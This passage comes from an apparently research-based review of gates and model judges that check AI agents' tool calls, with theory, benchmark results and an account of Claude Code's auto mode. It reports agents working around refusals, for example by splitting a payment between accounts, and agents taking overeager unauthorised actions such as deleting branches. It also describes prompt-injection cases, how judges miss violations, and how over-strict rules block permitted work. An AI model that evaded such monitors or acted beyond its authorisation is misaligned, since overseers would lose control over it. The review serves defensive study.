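which is correct only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65. If all ten react to the same fact, say that the agent has opened a customer's file, the true figure could be as low as 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores can add up and block an action to which no single policy objects, though they treat this mainly as a matter for testing.

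None of this matters for the transfer cap, because the function correctly returns 0 or 1. Values between 0 and 1 become important when applying a policy requires judgment.

### Missed violations against false blocks

Ray's second set of results covers rules that need judgement, such as the one on personal data. A judge scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more permitted actions. A theorem that the statisticians Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 implies that, for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors. A second model or a better prompt can bring a poor judge closer to that limit. To get past it, the judge needs more information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

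Ray checks the mathematics on an artificial judge that shows how steep the trade-off can be. The scores of permitted actions follow a bell curve, and those of violations follow the same curve moved up by 2.5 standard deviations. This is a good judge. Given one violation and one permitted action, it would score the violation higher about 96% of the time. Its error rates can be calculated exactly:

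| Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Real judges' scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are an illustration, not a forecast. But as long as the two groups of scores overlap, catching the last few missed violations typically adds the most false alarms per violation caught.

### How misses accumulate

A judge's error rate applies to a single decision, and an agent may take hundreds of steps in one task. Let *q* be the share of steps at which the agent proposes a violation, *b* the share of violations that the judge misses, and *H* the number of steps. The chance that a violation gets through at any one step is *qb*. If the steps are independent, the chance that none gets through in the whole task is (1 − *qb*)^*H*, so the chance of at least one missed violation is

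1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*

Suppose that 1% of steps are violations and the judge misses 5% of them. Then the chance that any given step is a missed violation, *qb*, is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The chance of at least one missed violation is about 9.5% over 200 steps and about 39% over 1,000. Lowering it to 1% over 1,000 steps would require a miss rate of about 0.1%, which the artificial judge could reach only by blocking 72% of permitted actions.

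The gate is more likely to fail against an attacker who can make the agent propose a violation at every step. With *q* at 100% and the same judge, the attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success and 45 for a chance of about 90%.

However, a judge's errors are often not independent, because they tend to cluster within tasks. A model that does not recognise a foreign tax number as personal data will probably miss it in every email of the task. In an extreme case, the judge misses every violation in 5% of tasks and none in the rest, so its average miss rate is still 5%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that a task contains a missed violation is then about 5% instead of 39%, but each bad task contains about ten of them. The expected number of missed violations per task is unchanged at 0.5. Clustering is therefore better for a company that fears any single leak, but worse for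 one that fears a large loss from repeated payments.

However the errors are related, the chance of at least one missed violation cannot exceed *H* × *q* × *b*, provided that *q* and *b* are the true averages with the gate running. This limit is 10% for 200 steps and 50% for 1,000, so the formula for independent steps is fairly close to the worst case in this example.

Ray uses the same kind of ceiling to derive a guarantee. The operator collects examples of real violations and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate per step is at most the tolerated risk divided by the number of steps. For a 5% risk over 200 steps, the limit is 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 labelled violations. With fewer, the method blocks everything, which is safe but useless. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by 200, but the test tasks must then resemble the deployed ones from beginning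 to end.

This guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, and it holds only if violations in deployment resemble those in the examples. An attacker will try to make them differ. If hidden text in a document can raise the judge's miss rate by half a percentage point, the limit for 200 steps rises from 5% to 105%, and a limit above 100% guarantees nothing.

### What blocking does to the next proposal

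The obvious source for the figures for *q* and *b* is a log of what the agent did before anyone installed the gate. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which a company first runs a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, then enables it once the results look right.

Ray proves that such data can't determine how the gate will perform. The proof compares two systems that behave identically as long as nobody blocks anything, and that give identical scores to the judge. They differ only after a block, when the agent in one does nothing harmful and the agent in the other may propose a new violation. Since the logs are the same, no analysis of them can tell the systems apart.

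The gate still stops more permitted actions in one system than in the other. Suppose 20% of first proposals are violations and the judge's score is uninformative, so the gate can avoid every miss only by blocking. In the harmless system, the gate blocks each first proposal and lets the second through, stopping an average of 0.8 permitted actions per task. In the other system, half of the second proposals are violations, so the gate has to block all of those too. It then stops an average of 1.3 permitted actions per task, over 60% more.

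The same could happen with the assistant. Without a gate, two agents might both pay 1,500, and their logs would show the same payment. If a gate refused the transfer, one might report back to the user while the other split the sum between two accounts belonging to the same supplier. OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal worked around the refusals, like the second agent. Ray's reruns with a working gate also produced some successful attacks that did not occur without the gate.

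A recording mode is still useful for finding rules that would block ordinary work on the first attempt. But testers have to block the agent's actions to learn how it reacts to refusals, preferably in a test environment where whatever it tries next can do no damage.

### Checking the rules themselves

Before relying on a set of rules, a company would want to know whether each one can ever take effect, because a rule that can't gives only the appearance of protection. For example, if one rule blocks transfers above a daily total of 1,000, another that requires approval above 5,000 will never apply.

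Whether software can check this depends on the language in which people write the rules. Ray shows that for a language with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every set of rules. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone can write rules that fire if and only if a given program halts. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program halts. The gate can still enforce these rules, because it only has to apply them to one action at a time.

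The question becomes answerable if counters can only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has separate counters. The transfer cap meets all three conditions. Once a total has passed 1,000, its exact value no longer matters, so the checker has only about a thousand cases to consider. Because all recipients follow the same rule, checking one of them is enough. In general, the checker's memory use grows only moderately with the size of the rule set, but its running time can grow very fast.

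Useful features can take a language outside these limits. For example, if the bank rejects a transfer that the gate has already counted, the operator will want to subtract it from the total, because otherwise the gate will refuse payments that the cap permits. A single subtraction doesn't make the rules impossible to analyse, but Ray's method no longer covers them. Basin and colleagues find a similar limit on deciding whether a monitor can enforce a policy at all. Software can decide this for policies that need only a fixed amount of memory, but not in general for policies that have to match nested pairs of events to any depth.

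Simpler checks catch many ordinary mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, compares each rule with the list of tools in milliseconds. One of its draft rules required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. For Cedar, a language of permit and forbid rules, existing software can find permissions that can never apply and combinations of rules that forbid everything. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) lists what such analysis can't decide, including whether a valid policy matches what the organisation meant and whether a pattern for detecting secrets catches all of them.

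The limits are much tighter when an agent writes a script and the gate has to approve it as a whole. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) builds on a construction by Alfonseca and colleagues, in which a program runs a long computation and then does something harmful. The program is dangerous only if the computation finishes, and again no general method can determine whether it will. A gate that approves only safe scripts must therefore refuse some safe ones. A gate that checks each action as the script runs avoids this problem because it can block the harmful action if the script reaches it. This is a strong theoretical reason to run an agent's code in a sandbox instead of trying to approve it by reading it.

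### What the theorems assume

All of these results treat actions as a list of clearly labelled events that pass the monitor one at a time. Schneider warned that much depends on the labels. For example, a rule against sending messages holds only if "send" covers every way the program could send one, including ways buried deep in the system. He also assumed that the program can neither bypass the monitor (complete mediation) nor corrupt it (tamper-proofing). The results apply only when both conditions hold, and the incidents of 2026 showed that they often do not.

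Ray's first theorem also ignores the side effects of a refusal. It assumes that a blocked action causes no delay or retry and leaves no trace in the gate's history. This is harmless for the cap, but it deprives a judge of evidence from earlier refusals. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses that evidence when it hands a session to a person after repeated refusals. Ray's later model of feedback can include these side effects, but only if somebody specifies how the agent responds to being blocked, and nobody has such a specification for a real agent.

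The theory covers human reviewers only if they judge perfectly. Ray can treat human approval as part of the gate if the reviewer's answers always keep the run within the policy, but makes no claim about reviewers who are tired or misinformed. The theorems also don't limit how long a decision can take, so a gate could satisfy all of them and still be too slow to use.

The theorems also don't show how many of a company's policies are like the transfer cap and how many are like the personal-data rule. Accumulating misses hardly matter to a company whose policies are nearly all like the transfer cap, but they are unavoidable for one that mainly worries about what its agents write in emails.

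## Experiments on rule-based gates, and the work of writing the rules

In theory, a gate with enough memory can enforce rules like the transfer cap. Experiments are needed to show whether people can write such rules correctly for a whole business, and what agents do after a refusal. Five research groups tested rule-based gates in 2026, mostly on simulated customer service, office work and coding. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lists three designs from 2025 among its predecessors. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. AgentSpec is a language for rules that take effect when a given event occurs. CaMeL takes the agent's plan from the user's request and keeps it separate from untrusted data, so that a hostile document cannot change the plan.

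### One rule at work

In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item and has to pay the difference in price. The agent handling the request reads a record in which an attacker has planted a note. According to the note, the customer has already approved the exchange, and the means of payment is a gift card, which belongs to the attacker. The agent treats the note as true and proposes the exchange with that card.

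The gate gives the note no weight. It looks up each fact that its rules need in a source that the agent cannot write to:

| Requirement | Where the gate looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | The shop's database | Met |
| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | The gate's own record of confirmations | Not met |
| The payment card is on the customer's account | The shop's database | Not met |

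One unmet requirement blocks the call before it reaches the shop's system. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer for confirmation. It asks, the customer confirms on a screen that the agent doesn't control, and the gate lets the corrected call through.

The agent can use the confirmation only once, and only for that exchange, with those details. This closes the gap in Kaptein and colleagues' sample rule, under which an approval for one email could cover a later, quite different one.

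If the gate cannot establish a fact, it refuses the call. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* instead let the call through if the check itself crashes. Refusing is safer but produces false blocks. In the experiments by Sankar and colleagues, 72 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped had broken no rule. They were stopped because the software that supplied the gate with facts had mishandled the precision of prices.

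### What "no violations" means

Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change orders, flights or phone contracts. The agent has tools and a written company policy. Five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a gate, with a gate that only refused, and with a gate that also gave reasons.

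Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether a customer had consented. With the gate, no forbidden call took effect.

That zero follows from the design, because the gate passes only calls that satisfy its rules and the researchers counted violations with the same rules. They also proved mathematically that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. Neither the count nor the proof can reveal a missing or incorrect rule. Their comparison with Progent is of limited use because they scored Progent on a different set of rules from the one it was enforcing. Forbidden calls took effect in 36 runs with Progent, more than without any gate.

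To look beyond their own rules, they had the largest Qwen model read each run and flag calls that broke the company's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without a gate and 6.5% of those with a gate that gave reasons. The second group contained 97 flagged calls, all of which the gate had allowed:

- 60 concerned matters that the gate's rules did cover, and here the two disagreed about the facts, mostly about whether the customer had consented;
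- 34 concerned matters for which the gate had no rule, such as handing a customer over to a human too early;
- three only read data.

The judge was sometimes wrong. It objected to turning on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad, a fact the gate could look up but the judge could not. And 14 of the 34 calls without a rule concerned the order in which the agent handled requests, which the company's policy doesn't regulate either. But some real requirements had never been written as rules, including a limit on how much extra data a customer may buy in total. In other cases the record of consent was wrong because a second model, used in place of the confirmation screen, made mistakes. One approval omitted the customer's limit on what they would pay.

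A fixed rule can depend on a fact that takes judgement to establish. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about airline bookings that depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which the gate has to extract from the conversation. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model classifies where each argument of a tool call came from, and the gate then applies fixed rules to that classification. Such gates are deterministic only after the facts are established, and their errors in establishing them resemble those of a model-based judge.

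The guarantee also covers only the calls that reach the gate. Toyoda and colleagues found that which calls reach it depends on where the operator places it.

### Effects on task success

It would be natural to expect a gate to cost some task success, since it stops agents from doing things. On τ²-bench the effect went in both directions. Three studies used the benchmark's airline and retail tasks, and in all three the gate did better on airline tasks:

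| Study | Airline, without and with the gate | Retail, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | 29.6% and 42.0% | 62.5% and 57.8% (eight tasks only) |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7% and 81.5% | 86.3% and 87.4% |
| Sankar and colleagues, gate with reasons | 68.8% and 71.2% | 73.9% and 66.0% |

*Reason Less, Verify More* offers a convincing explanation. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any correctly formed request, even to cancel a ticket that the policy says nobody may cancel. No error appears, so the agent tells the customer that all is well, but the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of the failures observed were silent in this way. A gate refuses the forbidden request, and the agent can still try something else. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate prevents fewer failures there and can introduce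 errors of its own. The slight loss on the eight retail tasks came largely from a bug in the gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

The airline gain held up in a repeat test with new random seeds and three times as many runs, where the success rate was 30.8% without the gates and 43.1% with them. The gain came mainly from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Consistency improved even more, with GPT-4o mini passing a task on all five attempts 8% of the time without the gates and 26% of the time with them. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gate checked the database, so the customer's story did not affect its decision.

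Stronger models benefit too, though probably less evenly. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with four attempts at each of 164 tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. As in the smaller study, nearly all the improvement came from combinations of task and model in which the gate had blocked something.

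These gains partly measure obedience to the policy, because the benchmark marks a task as failed if the database ends up in a forbidden state. A company whose agents rarely attempt forbidden changes would gain little.

Sankar and colleagues report no significant change in task success when their gate gives reasons (72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with it, over all tasks). In retail, however, success fell by nearly eight percentage points, and by almost 12 in a repeat test of one model with four attempts per task. This may be partly because one of their rules was stricter than the shop's policy. The rule allowed only one modification per order and stopped 158 calls, but they did not test its effect on task success. On the point estimates, the gate prevented forbidden changes in 28 runs and about 25 fewer tasks were completed, although the drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

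### A reason or a bare refusal

A refusal is often only a matter of missing paperwork. Sankar and colleagues sorted their 1,613 policy refusals by what would have put the call right:

| What the call needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool that belongs to the agent, not to the customer | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values, such as another payment method | 252 |
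| Nothing, because the action had already taken place | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Fewer than a tenth of the refusals were for something the policy forbids outright. In most of the others, an agent given the reason for the refusal can do something useful about it.

Giving agents reasons for refusals helped modestly. After a refusal without a reason, agents repeated the same call and were refused again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when they received a reason. The share of refused actions that an agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with reasons, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%, but in most of the tasks behind that fall the agent had never received a refusal, so the reasons cannot have caused those failures.

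The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* also returned a reason with every refusal, and the paper acknowledges that part of the improvement it reports may come from these messages rather than from the blocking. Even with a reason, one agent kept hitting the same gate and failed the task on all five attempts. A reason also tells an agent what it would have to change to get past the rule, which makes evasions such as splitting a payment between two accounts easier to find.

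Sankar and colleagues also tried having the gate find the correction itself. For each of the 252 refusals caused by wrong values, a program searched for a nearby call that it could prove the rules would allow. It found one for 88 refusals, most often by sending a refund back to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment had ended, so the agents never received these corrections. Also, a call that the rules permit is not always the one the customer wants.

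Retries account for much of the time that a gate adds. With 32 agents running at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.19 milliseconds at the gate and 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's side. Whole tasks on τ²-bench took at most 7% longer. The slowdown was greater in a system of five agents that studies the side effects of drugs, where each agent needed approval before querying a government database. Agents tended to query first, meet a refusal, obtain approval and query again, which raised the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The gate cut the number of unapproved queries across 15 runs from 40 to none, and every run still reached the right answer. Sankar and colleagues' search for corrections took a median of two milliseconds, but they don't report how much delay their gate adds to a call.

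### The same gate with different rules

Attacks test a gate harder than ordinary customers do, and under attack the choice of rules matters at least as much as the software that enforces them. Palumbo and colleagues built a gate called FORGE, which keeps a graph of which messages and documents may have influenced each action. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language of if-then statements from database research. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file may have influenced it. In a small test, an agent instructed in its prompt not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five attempts without the gate and in none with it.

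The researchers then ran two policies on the same gate using AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent was GPT-4o, and every condition also included AgentDojo's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
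|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Gate with the Fides policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Gate with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The Fides policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect and where the recipient or target came from. Both stopped nearly all attacks, but agents completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy. The gate was identical, so this difference came entirely from the rules. Even the provenance policy lowered task success by more than 20 percentage points, a large loss in an office where attacks are rare.

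In a more extreme example, Sankar and colleagues let agents on DTap, another benchmark of attacks, read data but authorised no changes. The success rate of attacks in which the harmful instruction came directly from the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the phone-company tasks, which rarely require changes, agents still succeeded about 75% of the time, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Rules this strict don't hinder agents that only look things up, but they are unusable for booking, trading or registering.

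The 289 attacks that still succeeded show a limit of all these gates, which check tool calls and have no effect on harmful text in the agent's reply. In these attacks, the gate allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Who wrote the rules, and how well

To adapt to a business, a gate needs rules that fit it, so somebody has to write them. In *Reason Less, Verify More* the researchers did so themselves, as short programs based on the airline's policy. They then compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution to see whether the gate had been right:

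| Check | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record that it wants to change? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change follow the rules for basic economy? | 18 | 15 |
| Does the request leave the number of passengers unchanged? | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, although baggage allowances are simple and the people who wrote the check had the whole policy in front of them. The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered task success. The researchers found the fault in the baggage check because the benchmark comes with correct answers. A company has no such answers and would have to learn of a similar error from complaints.

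Sankar and colleagues had a model draft the rules and corrected them by hand. They ended up with 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The paper does not report how many drafts were wrong or how long the corrections took, the two figures a company planning the same work would most want.

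The gate for DTap used a template of eight rules and a reviewed description of each of 199 tools, stating what a call to that tool reads or changes. One decision in this set-up blocked agents from registering patients, so nearly every later step in the medical tasks failed for lack of a patient. This was the first refusal in 992 of the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved without the gate but failed with it.

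Palumbo and colleagues can also use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct. The model may leave out a clause, misstate a condition or invent a rule. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Software can then look for contradictions and redundant rules. When a check fails, the fault may lie in the original policy, since ordinary language can be ambiguous in ways that a program can't.

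Zhang and colleagues went furthest in automating the writing of rules. A language model reads descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks, and proposes rules. A program called a solver then searches systematically for any situation in which the rules would permit something that a fixed list of safety requirements forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 went through ten rounds of this, people reviewed the result, and the rules stayed frozen during testing. The solver can prove that the rules never permit anything the listed requirements forbid, within the situations that the system can represent, but it cannot prove that the list is complete or that the rules leave people able to work.

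The results suggest that machine-written rules mostly err by blocking actions they should allow. In all six rows below, the agent was DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the tests came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer, open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to act on legitimate instructions from outside material.

| Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.7% | 8.6% |
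| GPT-5.5, ten rounds, human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five rounds, no review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| A second model, five rounds, no review | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| A third model, five rounds, no review | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Rules written for AgentDojo, applied to AgentDyn | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Every set of rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but the sets differed in how much ordinary work could still be done. Between the models that wrote rules without review, the difference was a factor of two. The value of human review is harder to determine, because the reviewed rules also came from a different model, with more rounds and more examples. The test was also somewhat easy, because the researchers divided pairs of tasks and attacks into training and test halves, so a task in the test may already have appeared in training with a different attack.

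### When tools or tasks change

The last row of that table is the closest these studies come to measuring change. Zhang and colleagues took rules that worked acceptably on one benchmark and applied them to another with different tools and tasks. Agents then completed 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules written for the new benchmark. In the opposite direction, they completed 22.4% instead of 75.5%. No attack succeeded in either direction.

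So if a gate blocks whatever it does not recognise, rules that meet unfamiliar work fail safely but also block legitimate tasks. The performance of the earlier designs also appears to depend on the kind of work. In the same experiments, agents using Progent completed 81.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks but only 21.7% of AgentDyn's, and with CaMeL the share fell from 20.4% to zero. These figures come from a competing team that had to adapt CaMeL to run it, so they may understate what CaMeL's designers could achieve.

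Blocking by default can also cause small failures. On DTap, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built stopped 5,792 calls whose effects it could not determine. Almost half were general commands to the operating system, where caution is sensible. But 44 were calls to a tool for asking permission, which the gate blocked because nobody had written a description of it.

Rules can also fail when the model changes. *Reason Less, Verify More* chose its checks while working with GPT-4o mini, then applied them unchanged to GPT-5.2. With the checks, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in an experiment run only once, but in three tasks the checks intervened and the model did worse than it had without them. A stronger model may take a legitimate approach that the weaker one never tried, and trigger a rule that nobody had tested against that approach.

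One way to reduce this upkeep is to write rules about effects instead of tools. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which can write the same command in many ways. Its gate runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does to files and the network, and applies the changes to the real system only if the policy allows them. A rule about uploading then works however the agent words the command, which avoids the weakness of the "git push" rule in Anthropic's example.

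The gate also follows data from file to file. In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, and the gate allows it. The agent then copies a confidential list of servers into the report. The gate allows this too, but marks the report as sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, the gate blocks it. The gate does not trace which data a script copies, so if a script reads a confidential file and then writes another, the gate treats the second as confidential too, which sometimes causes a false block.

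Sistla and colleagues used one policy for every task on two benchmarks of coding agents, with 344 hostile and 1,590 ordinary runs in total. The policy blocked every hostile run that was in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the ordinary runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The first result depends heavily on the scope, which excludes attacks through systems that the gate does not trace, such as databases, though the researchers say the gate can detect and block all contact with those systems. The scope also excludes attacks that are harmful only because of their meaning, such as a deliberate flaw in otherwise ordinary code.

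This design still requires some upkeep. The policy stays the same, but somebody has to list the sensitive files for each task. In a company, that list would change whenever a team created a new folder of customer data. But updating the list is easier than revising rules for every tool, and the people who own the data can do it without learning a policy language.

Another approach is to have a model write a new policy for each request. Palumbo and colleagues decided against this, because nothing guarantees that such a policy reflects what the user wanted. They fix their policies before the agent starts, and accept that these will not adapt to unforeseen tasks.

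Proof tools help maintain the rules by catching some editing mistakes. Lean rechecks the proofs after every policy change, so an edit that breaks a proven property fails before anyone deploys it. But this check doesn't detect when changes elsewhere make the rules outdated, for instance when a supplier gives a payment tool a new option that the rules don't mention.

### What fixed benchmarks leave out

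These experiments measure how well newly written rules work, for tools that do not change and a policy that fits in one document. None follows a set of rules through months of use. The test by Zhang and colleagues replaces all the tools and tasks at once, which is far harsher than a normal month in a company. Nobody has measured how many false blocks result when three tools out of 200 change, or how many hours it takes to find and repair them.

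The people who wrote the rules often also knew the test. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports that its researchers wrote the checks from the policy and evaluated them on the same set of tasks. The improvement was 30 percentage points, instead of 12, when they selected eight tasks with many of the errors that their checks catch. A company that tests a gate on its best-known problems should expect the improvement to be exaggerated in the same way.

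The evidence that gates raise task success comes from three studies that all use the same 50 airline tasks, so it is narrower than the number of studies suggests. *Reason Less, Verify More* looked for another independent benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and agents that tend to break them, and found none. Even this fixed set of tasks has needed maintenance, and the study used a corrected version because errors in the earlier answers had limited the score any agent could reach.

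A company's policies are also less tidy than the airline's. Two departments may have conflicting rules, a manager may grant an exception by phone, and long-standing customers may get terms that no document mentions. Somebody has to decide what the policy is before anyone can write a rule for it, whereas a benchmark comes with its policy already settled. When a rule is too strict, a benchmark's agents just fail their tasks, but a company's employees complain. The quickest remedy is to loosen the rule or switch it off, so a policy that stopped every attack in the laboratory may not still be in force a year later.

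## Experiments on gates that use a model's judgement

Policies that depend on what a text means or what a user intended need a model-based judge, because fixed code cannot assess either. A judge should also handle new tools better, because it can assess the use of a tool that no rule covers. Only experiments can show how many violations a judge misses and how many permitted actions it blocks.

### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

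Auto mode in Claude Code is probably the best-documented judge in commercial use. Anthropic describes it as a second model that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. In March 2026, Anthropic offered it to people who would otherwise turn off permission requests altogether, but still advised them to use isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic then made it the default for new sessions on most subscription plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

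The operator's deny and ask rules still run before the judge, according to Anthropic. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code without being judged. Some classes of routine action skip the judge, which saves time. All other actions go to the judge, which in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they cannot persuade the judge to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because hostile instructions mostly reach an agent through them. But those results can also contain evidence the judge needs. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the judge cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up.

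The judge did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The judge works in two passes. In the fast pass, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material in a slower pass and reasons before deciding. Most actions clear the fast pass, so the slow one rarely runs.

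The judge's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, including destroying data, sending data outside the company, disabling logs and skipping review on shared systems. Operators can change the list, add exceptions and name the repositories and domains they trust. By default, the judge trusts only the repository that the agent is working in. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches that the agent picked.

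When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program escalates to a person. If nobody is available, it stops.

The judge also checks tasks that one agent hands to another. The first agent's instruction reaches the second looking like a user's message, so a judge that ran only after the handover would treat the whole task as authorised. A separate detector scans tool results for hostile instructions, but it only adds a warning to what the agent reads.

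### Anthropic's tests of March 2026

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on the 52 overeager actions from real sessions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Real calls falsely blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

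The slow pass cancels about 810 of the fast pass's 850 false blocks, but it also lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the 1,000 leaks. Few developers would put up with the fast pass alone, because it would interrupt them at every twelfth call. A company with dangerous systems and staff who would accept the interruptions might still reasonably prefer it.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate for overeager actions "the honest number", and it is also the least certain. It reflects about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30% by Wilson's method. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 cases. The figure for leaks is much more precise, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%, but it comes from attacks that Anthropic generated, not mistakes that agents made.

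Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. The 52 cases exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a judge to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast pass and compare designs, and results on cases that guided a design tend to overstate its performance on new ones.

Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be wrong if overeager calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 is overeager, then over 10,000 calls the judge would stop about eight of the ten overeager ones and 40 harmless ones, so five of every six blocks would be wrong. That is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block, whereas a missed deletion may be permanent. But a count of blocks is poor evidence of harm prevented. Anthropic's August announcement cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include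 a block, as evidence that the judge is "doing real work". At a 0.4% rate, false blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 judged calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as covering a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

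### A test on 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reports a much worse figure. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four tasks on running computer systems: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. In the most explicit requests, for example, the user names the job to cancel, while in the least explicit the user only remarks that a stale job "could use attention". Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated environments, and the researchers examined all 253 actions that would change something.

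Of these actions, 142 affected something the user had not authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them (81.0%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap arises because auto mode did not send 93 of the 253 actions to the judge, and 51 of those were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions the judge did rule on, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. Unjudged actions therefore explain about 11 percentage points of the 64-point gap, and the rest must come from differences in the cases and the definitions.

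The cases were designed to be hard, with each environment putting authorised items next to very similar unauthorised ones, such as two jobs with nearly the same name but different owners. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work, where forbidden actions are probably easier to tell from permitted ones.

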